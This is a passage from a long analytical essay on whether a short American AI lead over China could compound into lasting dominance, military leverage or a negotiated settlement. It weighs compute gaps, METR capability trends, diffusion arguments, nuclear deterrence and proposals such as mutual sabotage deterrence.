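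These two descriptions are compatible, because a cycle can favour one side for years without ending the contest. But a similar cycle could favour China. Anthropic's unfavourable scenario describes the start of one, in which cheap Chinese models and data centres spread through poorer countries and give Beijing influence there. Anthropic also limits its hope to the period of change, wanting an international order led by democracies to be secure "through the transition" to transformative AI.

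### Three routes from a short lead to a lasting result

A two-year lead could have lasting consequences if it compounded, if the leader used it to dominate its rival, or if the leader used it to set rules that others kept following.

Compounding is an attractive route to a durable lead because it doesn't require threatening anyone. A developer with more chips can run more experiments, which lead to better algorithms and then better models. Once the models do AI research themselves, they speed up every later round. Anthropic expects an advantage in compute to turn into an advantage in algorithms and then into a durable lead in AI. For the gap to grow in months as well as in capability, the leader must get through each stage faster than the follower later does, and must keep its methods from leaking.

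Domination means acting before the rival catches up. The clearest example is the decisive advantage over nuclear-armed states that Aschenbrenner describes. Amodei came close to this view at the Council on Foreign Relations when he argued that whoever dominates AI will have "military and economic dominance everywhere". Nonzero's *Dario Amodei Isn't the Hero We Need* interprets Amodei's 2024 plan similarly, as a proposal for democracies to dominate autocracies with superior weapons. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei describes a milder form, in which a coalition with the best AI could contain autocracies and limit their abuses.

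A dominated country does not necessarily stay dominated. In 1919 the victors of the First World War limited the German army to 100,000 men, and in 1935 Hitler reintroduced conscription. To keep its dominance, a coalition that defeated China with AI would have to stop China from building equally good AI for generations, probably by inspecting or controlling its data centres. Amodei told Schneider that he did not think crushing America's adversaries would work, and he told Patel that it would be wrong for one side to take complete control. When Patel asked about a passage in *The Adolescence of Technology* that raises the idea that autocracy becomes unacceptable once powerful AI exists, Amodei replied that he had been exploring this view without necessarily endorsing it. He said that a commitment to overthrow every authoritarian government would give those governments a reason to do dangerous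 things now.

Amodei has come to favour rule-setting, in which the leader uses its bargaining power to establish institutions that others keep after its lead has gone. In 1945 the main victors of the Second World War gave themselves permanent seats and vetoes on the United Nations Security Council, and Britain and France still have theirs long after losing their empires. Amodei told Patel that "initial conditions matter" and that he wants democracies to have the stronger hand when countries negotiate the "rules of the road" for AI. He told Schneider that the long-run goal is some form of international governance and a "stable equilibrium", which he hopes the United States will lead in setting up. Anthropic likewise describes its proposed lead as a way for democracies to get favourable terms from authoritarian states.

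Patel doubted that there would be a good moment for such a negotiation. In an interview three years earlier, he had asked Amodei about a turning point two or three years away, but by 2026 AI had just kept improving and spreading. Amodei answered that there might be one critical moment, several, or a longer window in which AI gives one side a large military advantage. For example, a country might become able to break into every computer system that lacked an equally good defence. If each such advantage were small or brief, the leader would never have much to bargain with.

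Rules may last longer than either alternative, but they would give democracies the least complete victory, because China would have to accept them and its government is unlikely to agree to give up its own power. The result might be peaceful and stable, but it would not be the worldwide success of liberal democracy that Fukuyama had in mind.

### The strongest argument, premise by premise

The strongest case for racing combines these routes with claims about control, government and time. It needs six premises, and no advocate has set out the whole case.

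1. Democracies keep their lead until AGI arrives.
2. The lead then grows, or democracies convert it into power or rules before China catches up.
3. The AI stays under human control.
4. The winner stays democratic.
5. The order that the winner creates persists for a very long time.
6. Without a democratic victory, the outcome would be much worse and would also last.

If all six are true, democracies may have reason to accept serious risks in order to win.

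The first premise could fail through theft. *Dario Amodei on DeepSeek and Export Controls*, a post on the forum LessWrong, objects that by default China and several other countries could almost immediately steal the first AI smarter than almost all humans. A reader there suggests in reply that the thieves would probably lack the compute to compete. Amodei told Schneider that protecting the best models from foreign governments for two years would be very hard but possible, with help from American counterintelligence and from AI that is good at cybersecurity. He added that running a stolen model is not that difficult, but using it to develop the next one is much harder because its owners have fitted it to their own computers. China might therefore steal a working country of geniuses without gaining the ability to improve it as fast as its developers could.

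Control and democracy are separate premises because a country could reach superintelligence first and still fail to secure a free future. If its AI escaped human control, no government would have won. If its leaders used obedient AI to abolish elections, they would have created the tyranny that the race was supposed to prevent. Amodei, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, warns of a "surprise seizure of power" within democracies, for example by a government with an automated drone army. He also hopes that, with quick action, AI could help create stronger and more durable guarantees of liberty than people have ever had. That hope concerns the fifth premise, but a democracy lets its citizens change almost everything, so it is not obvious what would keep a free order in place for centuries.

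The sixth premise depends on whether a democratic victory is compared with a world ruled from Beijing, which is the obvious alternative, or with something else, such as a rough balance of power or an agreement to slow down. In its introduction to the *2028* paper, Anthropic warns that Chinese companies might overtake American ones, but in the detailed version of the bad scenario they are still a few months behind. That world may well be more dangerous and less free, but nothing in the scenario makes it permanent.

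Amodei has a better argument that the alternative would last. He fears that even a balance of power could leave the world divided into autocratic blocs, as in George Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four*, with each government repressing people who have no powerful AI of their own. This supports the sixth premise but weakens the second. If China's rulers could entrench themselves under a balance of power, they could probably also do so while two years behind. A democratic lead might protect people outside China, but freeing China's citizens would require domination, a settlement or a change from within.

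The premises also have to be true together. Someone who gave each of the first five an 80 per cent chance, assuming the earlier ones held, would give all five together only about a one-in-three chance. Those odds of a lasting free order might still be worth pursuing, depending on what happens if a premise fails. Failure of the second might mean no worse than continued competition, while failure of the third could be a catastrophe for everyone. An advocate of racing has to count those outcomes too, and show that a race offers better odds than an agreement or a slower pace.

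### The defensive argument

A more modest argument for staying in the race is that democracies must not fall so far behind China that it could coerce them, which does not require winning anything permanent. Bauschard, who rejects most of Amodei's account of the race, agrees that democracies should keep enough technological, economic and military strength to deter aggression and defend themselves. He objects to going further, and asks which capabilities a country must lead in, by how much and for how long, and how a marginal advantage in AI models would become military domination. For deterrence, a rough answer is enough. Democracies must be strong enough that China does not expect to gain from an attack or a threat.

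The defensive argument does not need the second or fifth premise, because it does not require a lead to grow or an order to persist. It needs only a weak form of the first, since it would still hold if democracies were level with China, or slightly behind, when AGI arrives. It also needs only half of the sixth, because twenty years of Chinese coercion would be worth preventing even if it then ended. It still requires the third, because democracies cannot defend themselves with AI that nobody controls. The fourth is less essential here, because an American autocracy could still deter China, though its citizens would have less freedom to defend.

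One drawback of the modest argument is that it offers no end to the competition. Advocates of a decisive victory ask people to accept a few years of danger in exchange for lasting safety. Deterrence requires democracies to keep up year after year, as nuclear powers have done since the 1950s, until the rivals agree on limits or progress slows.

It may also be less modest than it looks. If a runaway advantage is possible, a country that was six months behind at the wrong moment might never recover, and the only sure way to avoid falling behind would be to stay well ahead. Amodei has other reasons to distrust parity. He told Schneider that if the two countries were evenly matched, almost nothing would stop both from pushing ahead, and like Aschenbrenner he wants a two-year lead partly to make time for safety. He told Patel that wars are more likely when each side expects to win. But China's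 leaders could reason the same way, and only one country can have a two-year lead.

Amodei's September 2026 call for a slowdown can rest on the defensive argument alone. The last of its three steps is for democratic governments to seek coordination with authoritarian ones. He thinks even one or two extra years of work on safety could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong. Stan (2026), in *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*, reports that he also asked Washington to sell China no powerful AI chips or chipmaking equipment, and to crack down on smuggling and on remote access to data centres outside China. As the article's title indicates, Beijing did not regard the plan as defensive. These restrictions could protect democracies from Chinese coercion or help them coerce China, and Chinese officials have no easy way to tell which Washington intends.

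## Does a lead in AI grow by itself?

Amodei and Anthropic hope a short lead in AI could compound into a lasting one. But so far, Chinese developers have stayed within a few months of American ones while using far fewer chips.

### How a lead would compound

The process starts with experiments. AI developers own many more chips than they need to train the models they release. DeepSeek put the cost of training its V3 model at about $6 million, but Amodei estimated that the chips DeepSeek reportedly owned had cost about $1 billion. Developers use the extra chips to test ideas and train models that are not ready for release.

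A successful experiment may produce what Amodei calls a compute multiplier, an improvement that gets the same result from less compute. With a multiplier of 2, a model that would have cost $10 million to train costs $5 million. He says every leading company regularly finds multipliers of about 1.2, sometimes one of about 2, and once in a while one of about 10. Three multipliers of 1.2 and one of 2 would together make the same chips about three and a half times as productive.

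Companies usually use these savings to build a more capable model. A company with more chips therefore gains twice, because it can run more experiments and apply each discovery to a larger training run. Anthropic concludes that better algorithms multiply the value of compute but cannot replace it.

The feedback loop is complete when AI models do the research themselves. A developer with more chips can then run more AI researchers, and each new model makes all of them more productive. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) applies similar reasoning to the whole economy, arguing that even if Chinese models became as good as American ones, the United States could use its extra compute to run about ten times as many "AI workers".

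By late 2026, AI had begun to speed up its own development. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, studied internal data at Anthropic and found that AI was improving about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reports that the true figure could be from 1.3 to 3 times, and that METR attributed most of the increase to AI doing AI research. METR saw no bottleneck that would stop progress from accelerating further.

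Outsiders cannot check much of this. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, because it might help other developers move faster. If publishing that evidence could help Anthropic's competitors, so could a leak or a spy.

### Faster progress does not mean a longer lag

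METR's finding means that AI research is speeding up. But the leader's advantage may not be growing, because a follower that reaches the same stage gets the same help from its own AI.

Suppose an American developer takes 12 months to get from one level of AI to the next, and a Chinese developer starts three months later. If the Chinese developer also takes 12 months, it finishes three months behind, as it started. If it takes 18 months, it finishes nine months behind. The lead, measured in time, grows only if the follower takes longer than the leader did to make the same advance, despite being able to learn from the leader's example.

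A constant lag can still produce a widening gap in ability. METR measures ability with a "time horizon", the time a skilled person needs for a task that a model has a 50% chance of completing. The best models' horizons doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025, according to METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026). *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) puts the doubling time at about 3.6 months by November 2026. If the doubling time is *d* and the lag is *L*, the leader's horizon is 2^(*L*/*d*) times the follower's. The last column below assumes the leader has a horizon of 27 hours, about the longest that METR reported for a public model in November 2026.

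| Lag | Ratio when horizons double every 7 months | Ratio when they double every 3.6 months | Follower's horizon at the faster pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 1.3 | 1.8 | 15 hours |
| 12 months | 3.3 | 10 | 2.7 hours |
| 24 months | 11 | about 100 | 16 minutes |

At the faster pace, a one-year lead is worth about as much as a two-year lead was before.

The doubling time seems fairly reliable. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data to allow for uncertainty about how long people take to do the tasks, and the doubling time always changed by less than 10 per cent. A 10 per cent error would put the ratio for a 12-month lag between 8 and 13. The horizons could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but an error that affects both countries' models equally does not change the ratio between their horizons.

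The ratio is harder to interpret. A system that can complete tasks ten times as long is not necessarily ten times as capable. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, analysed 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that moving from three-minute to 30-minute tasks was much easier for AI than moving from 30-minute to five-hour tasks, although both are tenfold increases.

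The tasks are also mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that they have clear instructions and a score that a computer can calculate, whereas most jobs involve other people and goals that are harder to specify. AI does worse on messier work. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026) compares an extrapolation from METR's measurements with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. For tasks that AI completes 80% of the time, the extrapolation gave a horizon of 26.7 hours in September 2026, compared with about 12 minutes from OpenAI's data and about nine from Google's. Naam also found that OpenAI's internal horizon was growing much more slowly than the extrapolation predicted. If so, a three-month lag would matter less in real work than the table suggests. Anthropic has not published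 comparable data, and its models may be further ahead.

A hundredfold ratio in task length does not mean a hundredfold military advantage, because an army also needs factories, fuel, trained people and weapons that work in bad weather, none of which METR tests. But the ratio could also understate a lead. If only one side's AI can find and combine flaws in the other's computer systems without human help, that side has an ability its rival lacks, even if it is only a few months ahead.

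### The gap in compute is large

By most estimates, China makes only a small fraction of the compute that the United States and its allies do. Anthropic cites an analysis in which Huawei produces 4 per cent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2 per cent in 2027. CFR's *China's AI Chip Deficit* gives the same figures, based on assumptions generous to Huawei, including that it makes two million AI chips in 2026 and four million in 2027. Huawei's output still halves relative to Nvidia's, because Nvidia's total output grows much faster.

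The research group Epoch AI attributes the shortage mainly to a lack of high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that sits beside the processor in an AI chip. If Huawei had only Chinese-made memory, its output could stay at around 1 per cent of Nvidia's through 2028. Even if it smuggled in ten times as much usable memory as China made for it that year, its output would reach only about 11 per cent of Nvidia's.

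Chinese developers also use foreign chips, so their total compute depends heavily on American policy. IFP, a think tank in Washington, estimates that with no exports and no smuggling, the United States would get 21 to 49 times as much of the AI compute produced in 2026 as China would. Unlimited sales of Nvidia's H200, a powerful chip from an earlier generation, would cut that to between 1.2 and 6.7 times. Anthropic cites a study that estimates the American advantage at about 11 times if Washington tightens its restrictions.

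It isn't clear how long a lead in compute would keep America ahead, because that depends on how fast training costs fall. Suppose China has an eleventh of America's compute but knows the same methods. If training costs keep falling about fourfold a year, as Amodei estimated, China could match today's best American model in about 21 months, when the model would cost an eleventh as much to train. If AI-driven research made costs fall sixteenfold a year, China would need about ten months.

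On this simple model, a fixed advantage in compute gives a fixed lag, and faster progress makes the lag shorter. The lag grows only if the advantage in compute grows or the leader keeps its methods secret. If China's share of compute halved, as Huawei's share of chip production does in the forecast for 2027, the lag would grow by about six months at the slower rate of progress and three months at the faster one.

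### The gap in models is small

Chinese models have been closer to the best closed models than the simple model predicts. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) compares models whose weights anyone can download with the best closed models, using an index that combines scores from many tests. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot. It scored 337, a level that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The best closed model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368.

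A lag measured to the present day grows by a day every day until the follower releases something better, so it is fairer to compare models on their release dates. DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind at its release in January 2025, Kimi K3 was 95 days behind, and Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when Moonshot published its weights on 4 November. Three releases from two companies are weak evidence of a trend, but they give no sign that the lag is growing.

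In 2025 Amodei thought that the major American companies had only two to three times as many chips as DeepSeek, and he expected export controls to widen this gap greatly. Even if they have, public Chinese models do not yet lag further behind American ones.

Combining Raschka's lags with METR's doubling times gives a rough estimate of the gap in ability. A lag of 130 days at the old pace and one of 64 days at the new pace both correspond to a ratio of about 1.5 in task length. On that estimate, China's lag shrank by about enough to keep the relative gap in ability constant. The lags and doubling times come from different tests, so the exact figures matter less than the fact that the gap did not widen.

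Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) reaches a similar result from METR's data. It puts open-weight models about 4.4 months behind closed ones, which can complete tasks 1.74 times as long. It also finds that the length of task open models could complete was doubling every 3.9 months, compared with every 5.5 months for closed models. If both trends continued, open models would catch up in less than a year. This is weaker evidence about China than Raschka's dates, because Mozilla campaigns for open technology and some of the open models are American.

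Unreleased models make all of these comparisons uncertain. Raschka notes that companies may have reached the same scores earlier in private. If an American company finished a model three months before releasing it, a Chinese model that appeared to be three months behind would be six months behind. Mowshowitz points out that public models alone might suggest steady progress with a single jump in ability, whereas Anthropic's unreleased models show that progress has accelerated. Chinese companies have private models too, and Anthropic believes they now tend to keep their best ones to themselves, so Kimi K3.1 Pro may not be the best model in China.

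#### How Chinese developers keep up

Anthropic attributes the narrow gap to evasion of American rules as well as to Chinese talent. It cites a criminal case in which US prosecutors charged a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro and two others with diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers to China. Amodei argued in 2025 that a country could hide $1 billion of smuggling but would struggle to hide $10 billion, and that a million chips might be physically hard to smuggle. At the price he assumed, about $20,000 a chip, $2.5 billion would buy at most 125,000 chips. That is enough for serious research, but he thought powerful AI would require millions.

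Chinese companies can also rent chips abroad. Anthropic cites a *Financial Times* report that Alibaba and ByteDance train their leading models in data centres in Southeast Asia, on chips that American companies are not allowed to sell to China. This can be legal, because American export law covers the sale of a chip but not its use over the internet from another country.

Distillation requires less hardware and lets a developer get some of the results of the leader's research without repeating it. Anthropic says that Chinese companies have created thousands of fraudulent accounts for this purpose, and that they also use American models to help with their own research. The political scientist Jeffrey Ding doubts that Chinese companies depend on large-scale distillation. He adds that Anthropic is poorly placed to make the accusation, since it paid $1.5 billion to settle claims that it had pirated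 half a million books.

Distillation tends to keep a lag constant. Each time the leader releases a better model, the follower can learn from it, but copying alone will not take the follower past the leader. Distillation also works only on models that the follower can use. In April 2026, Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview, which is unusually good at finding security flaws, only to selected partners. If American companies kept their best models for their own research, Chinese developers could not distil them, and the lag could grow without appearing in any public comparison.

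The leader would still have to stop theft. A reader commenting on *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world* on LessWrong suggests that this will become easier when AI does all the research. At present, thousands of employees know something worth stealing. If only AI systems in a data centre knew the secrets, there would be nobody to bribe or recruit, and a country further into an intelligence explosion could probably defend itself better against hackers. The reader concludes that a head start of years, and maybe of months, would then be enough to outgrow everyone else. This is a plausible way for the lag to start growing, but a company that cannot let its staff understand its own research would also find it harder to notice if the AI had gone wrong.

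### Ding's objection: new technologies spread slowly

A country can have much better AI than its rival without being much richer or stronger, because its companies and armed forces have to learn to use it. In ChinAI's *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition*, a response to Anthropic's *2028* paper, Ding argues that this usually takes decades. He found the same slow pattern in each of the more than ten general-purpose technologies he has studied. These are technologies, such as electricity, that eventually affect almost every industry. Electricity changed armies gradually, mostly through communications, transport and logistics, and less through weapons.

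Anthropic expects much faster change. It writes that a government could deploy a new military ability from an AI model "in weeks, not years". Ding replies that Anthropic bases this on the war in Ukraine, where he thinks commentators have exaggerated the importance of AI in drones. He also mocks the company for moving its date for transformative AI from 2026 or 2027 to 2028.

Ding thinks the United States is better than China at spreading technology. China has large cloud-computing companies, for example, but its businesses use cloud computing at half the American rate. He calls this China's "diffusion deficit". Anthropic fears that China might make up for weaker models by adopting them faster. If Ding is right, China would find that hard to do, and American policymakers would have less to fear from a close race.

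Slow adoption would also change the case for export controls. If AI takes ten years or more to affect national power, China has time to build its own chip industry, and controls give it a reason to hurry. Some events in 2026 fit this worry. South China Morning Post's *China's AI ascent leaves Trump stark choice* reports that Beijing kept out Nvidia's H20 and H200 chips even after Washington allowed their sale, and that DeepSeek announced in April that it was moving to Huawei chips. IFP estimates that one American rule could have let up to a million chips into China, with about four times the computing power of the chips China could make in a year. Beijing was apparently willing to give up a lot of computing power to depend less on Nvidia.

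The main reply to Ding is that AI might speed up its own spread. Unlike electricity, AI can do research and may be able to help organisations adopt it. Ding considers this possibility briefly, describing an experiment in which three OpenAI engineers built a software product without writing any code by hand. For a time they spent every Friday cleaning up the AI's poor work, and their main job became designing the conditions in which it could do better. He expects a whole economy or army to take far longer to make such changes. One reader objected that Ding gave recursive self-improvement only a single sentence and did not take seriously the chance of very rapid progress.

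METR's later evidence strengthens the reader's objection about research. AI companies are small compared with an army and know their own models best, so they can adopt AI long before the rest of the economy. AI progress could therefore compound inside these companies even if Ding is right about everything outside them. But the history Ding describes still matters for the race, because if armies take ten years to absorb a new generation of AI, a rival two years behind in AI models could catch up before either army had changed much.

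### Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?

A lead in AI could also compound through economic growth, without any change in a country's army. Tom Davidson sets out this argument in Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), which he describes as speculative. For decades, countries' economies have doubled about every 30 years. If two countries grow at the same steady rate, the larger stays ahead by the same ratio. Davidson thinks AGI could change this, because a country could spend its output on AI and robots that produce still more output, so its growth rate would rise as it grew. Most economists do not expect AGI to speed up growth significantly.

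Davidson illustrates the idea with the equation *Y*(*t*) = *Y*₀ / (1 − *kY*₀*t*), where *Y*₀ is a country's starting output, *t* is time and *k* is a constant. A country's growth rate is then proportional to its output. If two economies with outputs of 2 and 1 start by growing at 10 and 5 per cent a year, the larger produces three times as much as the smaller after five years (4 against 1.3) and eleven times as much after nine (20 against 1.8). After ten years the equation gives the larger economy infinite output, so no real economy could keep growing this way.

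Yet the smaller economy in this example is always exactly ten years behind. It reaches size 4 in year 15, and the larger one reached it in year 5. The gap in size widens enormously because growth keeps getting faster. Davidson accepts that the others will therefore catch up when the leader reaches the limits of technology and stops growing.

The rest of the world could also form a trading bloc and outgrow a leading country that has less than half of world output, because countries that trade with one another grow together. The United States has about a quarter. Davidson thinks AI could raise its share to about 70 per cent if its economy grew relative to others as much as Britain's did in the Industrial Revolution. The United States and its allies together already have more than half.

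No country makes everything it needs. The United States now buys its machines for printing advanced chips from the Netherlands, and if it stopped trading, it would have to rediscover how to make them. Davidson imagines output falling to a third of its previous level for a time. He thinks a country might accept that if its economy were doubling every year or faster, since it would soon recover. He also thinks a country could separate from its partners gradually.

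Davidson is least sure about the spread of technology. Followers can copy discoveries that the leader had to pay for, as Japan and China did in the twentieth century. When OpenAI announced its o1 model, even the graph it published made similar models much easier to build. Robots and chips are harder still to protect, because a buyer can take them apart. Davidson also expects American companies to sell AI to countries that have the factories and workers. For example, an American AI might teach workers at a German factory to build advanced robots, which would then build more robots in Germany.

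Davidson concludes that the leading country could probably outgrow the world, but only with a large and well-coordinated effort to stop others from copying it. He thinks the most likely way is for the United States and its allies to extend their chip controls so they can outgrow authoritarian countries. This plan resembles Amodei's entente, but it conflicts with Amodei's aim of sharing AI's benefits with more and more countries, because China might copy advanced machines from any country that receives them.

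Davidson describes how a temporary economic lead could become permanent. Less than a billionth of the Sun's energy reaches the Earth, so nearly all of it is available only in space. If a country had 90 per cent of world output when large-scale industry in space became possible, it might claim 90 per cent or more of the solar system's resources and keep them after others had caught up in technology. Davidson does not claim that the country would succeed. Other countries might anticipate the plan, and he leaves out the possibility that they would use force to prevent it.

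### How fast a lead would have to grow

The argument for racing depends on a much larger lead than American companies appear to have. Anthropic hopes for 12 to 24 months by 2028, and Aschenbrenner wanted about two years. If Chinese developers were three months behind in December 2026, they would be 12 months behind by December 2028 only if they made just 15 months' worth of American progress in those two years, or about five-eighths of the American pace. That could happen if the United States closed the main loopholes and its advantage in compute kept growing.

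For America's lead to reach 24 months by December 2028, China's best AI would then have to be only as good as America's was in December 2026. Chinese developers would have taken two years to make the progress that American developers made in three months. By Raschka's dates, Chinese open-weight models improved about a tenth faster than the American frontier between January 2025 and November 2026. Export controls alone are unlikely to slow China to one-eighth of the American pace. That would probably take an intelligence explosion whose methods and models China could neither copy nor steal.

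An intelligence explosion could also make a short lead very valuable without lengthening it. For a three-month lead to let the leader's AI complete tasks a hundred times as long as China's could, the length of tasks AI can complete would have to double about every two weeks, eight times as fast as METR measured in November 2026. If China followed the same path, this gap would close within three months of the leader's progress levelling off. The leader would therefore have a few months at most to use it to gain something lasting.

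## Could a lead be turned into a settlement that China accepts?

Aschenbrenner and Amodei want democracies to turn a short lead into military superiority and use it to get China to accept a bargain. Whether this would work depends on how quickly better AI produces better weapons, and on whether China's leaders would prefer the bargain to a fight.

### From better AI to military dominance

Aschenbrenner's main historical evidence is the Gulf War of 1991. Iraq had the fourth-largest army in the world and plenty of time to dig in. Attackers normally want three to five times as many troops as dug-in defenders, but the American-led coalition had about the same number at best. *Situational Awareness* reports that 292 coalition soldiers and 20,000 to 50,000 Iraqis died. The coalition destroyed more than 3,000 Iraqi tanks and lost 31 of its own.

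Aschenbrenner credits this to a lead of 20 to 30 years in military technology, including guided bombs, early stealth aircraft and tank sights that worked at night and in dust storms. He expects superintelligence to fit as much progress into a lead of one to three years.

The Gulf War shows that technology can outweigh numbers, but the coalition had already spent many years building its weapons and training people to use them. A country two years ahead in AI would at first have only better designs. As Bauschard points out, AI-driven drones also require minerals, factories, energy, engineers and military units that can move them to the battlefield. China is the world's largest manufacturer, so it might make up for somewhat worse drones by building many more of them.

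The size of the lead matters too. *Against racing to AGI* illustrates this with numbered levels of AI progress. A country at level 30 might be able to dominate one at level 15 but not one at level 29. Hacking is the most likely exception, because it needs no factories and a slightly better AI might find a weakness that the other side's AI had missed. Even then, the victim might repair its systems within days or weeks.

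The Gulf War is also a poor example of a lasting settlement. The coalition stopped well short of Baghdad, and Saddam Hussein crushed the uprisings that followed. He ruled for another twelve years, while the United States and its allies patrolled the skies over Iraq and kept up sanctions, and Iraq obstructed the United Nations' weapons inspectors. The United States removed Saddam only by invading in 2003, and then spent years fighting an insurgency.

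### Could AI disarm a nuclear power?

Unlike Iraq in 1991, China has nuclear weapons. It has more than 600 warheads and can launch missiles from underground silos, trucks and submarines. To impose terms on China safely, the United States would have to destroy or block nearly all of those missiles.

Aschenbrenner thinks superintelligence could do this by finding submarines, sabotaging missiles with tiny drones and building thousands of interceptors. As an example of missile defence, he cites Iran's attack on Israel in April 2024, when Israel, the United States and their allies intercepted a reported 99 per cent of about 300 missiles and drones. Those weapons carried conventional explosives, and many were slow drones. If 1 per cent of 300 nuclear missiles got through, they could destroy three cities.

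Suppose China had 300 nuclear missiles, an American first strike had a 95 per cent chance of destroying each one, and American defences had a 95 per cent chance of stopping each one that survived. Each missile would have a 1 in 400 chance of reaching its target. The chance of at least one getting through would be 1 − 0.9975³⁰⁰, or about 53 per cent. If both the strike and the defences were 99 per cent effective, the chance would fall to about 3 per cent.

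This calculation treats each missile separately, but a single mistake could let many through. China's main type of missile submarine carries twelve missiles, so an attacker that overlooked one submarine would face all twelve.

In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a collection of essays by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, the Stanford political scientist James Fearon doubts that AGI could make such an attack reliable. An attacker could never test the whole plan against the real target. The defender could use decoys, move its weapons at random, disconnect its command systems from outside networks and find other ways to deliver a bomb. Fearon concludes that even a country with an enormous economic and conventional military advantage could not safely invade a nuclear-armed rival. He worries more that AGI will help small groups make biological or chemical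 weapons.

Aschenbrenner could reply that Fearon underestimates superintelligence, which might find a method nobody has thought of, such as a way to deactivate nuclear weapons remotely. Nobody can rule this out, but an American president would need great confidence in the method before relying on it. Robert McNamara, the defence secretary during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, later estimated that the United States had about seventeen times as many strategic warheads as the Soviet Union at the time. President Kennedy still would not risk a first strike, because a few Soviet weapons might have survived it.

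An AI lead that could not disarm China might still make nuclear war more likely. *Against racing to AGI* warns that if governments merely believe a rival can find their weapons, they may prepare to launch at shorter notice and take ambiguous warnings more seriously. China could therefore respond to better American sensors by planning to fire its missiles before an attack arrived, which would raise the risk of a mistaken launch.

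Amodei is less certain than Aschenbrenner and worries mainly about an attack on democracies. *The Adolescence of Technology* suggests that powerful AI might find and strike submarines, manipulate the people who operate nuclear weapons, or hack the satellites that detect launches. Amodei accepts that all of this may be infeasible but thinks the stakes are too high to rely on that. He wants nuclear-armed democracies to strengthen their deterrents, but says nobody knows which defences would work. Chinese planners could use the same argument to justify strengthening China's deterrent against American AI.

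#### Pressure short of nuclear war

A country with better AI might not need to disarm its rival. Amodei asks whether a democracy would use nuclear weapons to stop a swarm of drones, even one that might conquer it. He also suggests that AI surveillance and propaganda could take over a country without a clear moment when a nuclear response would make sense.

The United States could use its own lead in the same way, by hacking Chinese computer systems or using drones to break a blockade of Taiwan. China would be unlikely to start a nuclear war over either. American pressure might therefore win real concessions on Taiwan, trade or the treatment of other countries.

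A permanent settlement would require much more. If the United States demanded that the Chinese Communist Party give up power, or accept a position from which others could remove it at any time, the party's leaders would have little to lose, and a Chinese nuclear threat would be most believable. A lead is therefore more likely to bring limited concessions than an "eternal 1991".

### Why China might act first

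If China's leaders expected to become permanently weaker, they would have a reason to attack or sabotage the American project before the United States gained a decisive advantage.

Aschenbrenner recognises this danger, writing that at first "the incentives for first-strikes will be tremendous". In a footnote, he argues that rivals will want to disable the leader's superintelligence clusters in the short period before its lead becomes irreversible, because they will lose their chance once it has built impenetrable missile defences or enough drones. He also notes that people who study Taiwan expect China to be ready to invade by 2027, about when he expects AGI. Taiwan makes most of the world's advanced chips, which he compares to most of the world's uranium lying under Berlin in 1960.

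Aschenbrenner sees this as a reason to seek a large lead. He thinks China would negotiate once it knew it could not win, and he wants to offer a deal partly to prevent "last-ditch military attempts" at sabotage. But if China's leaders learned that they could not win, they would also learn that they had little time left to attack. Bauschard similarly writes that a large American lead could look to China "like a closing window".

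In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Karl Mueller argues that stability depends on what leaders believe about AGI, regardless of what it can do. Even if Fearon is right that AI cannot disarm a nuclear power, Chinese leaders might strike if they believed it could. American officials could encourage that belief by repeating Aschenbrenner's claim that a lead of a few months could be decisive.

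Researchers disagree about whether a faster race would be more or less dangerous. Sarah Kreps thinks the worst period is before AGI arrives, when neither government knows what the other has. She argues that a faster and more open race might shorten this period and give both sides a clearer picture of each other's capabilities. Miles Brundage replies that speed is dangerous because it encourages companies and governments to neglect safety and security. He also warns that a country that thinks its nuclear deterrent is about to fail may feel it has to strike first. The openness Kreps proposes would be difficult for the United States, since it would help China copy American methods as well as understand American intentions.

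Open war would still be an extreme choice because it would expose China's cities to nuclear attack. China's leaders might prefer to catch up through spying and investment, as they have been doing. Covert sabotage would also be less risky than war and easier to deny.

### Deterrence by threatened sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang propose using the threat of sabotage to keep the peace. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang founded the data company Scale AI. They call their plan Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after mutual assured destruction, the Cold War condition in which neither superpower could start a nuclear war without being destroyed in return.

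Under MAIM, if one country tried to dominate the others through AI, its rivals would disable its AI project before it succeeded. They might begin with covert cyberattacks, such as corrupting a training run, and go as far as bombing data centres. Knowing this, no government would try. Hendrycks and colleagues think the leading AI powers are already in this position, because data centres are large and easy to damage. They want governments to make the situation safer by agreeing on how they would escalate and by building data centres away from cities.

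*Superintelligence Strategy* directly challenges Aschenbrenner's national project, because Hendrycks and colleagues think China would not wait for the United States to gain a monopoly. If they are right, neither country could win the race to superintelligence. Both would have strong AI, but they would get superintelligence only by agreeing to develop it together.

Critics mostly accept that a country might sabotage its rival's AI, but they doubt that the threat would keep the peace. Wildeford, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, contrasts MAIM with nuclear deterrence, where the red line is obvious because a government knows when a nuclear weapon has exploded on its territory. AI improves gradually, and no single training run marks the start of a bid for domination. China might see a new American model as an intolerable threat when the developers saw it as an ordinary product.

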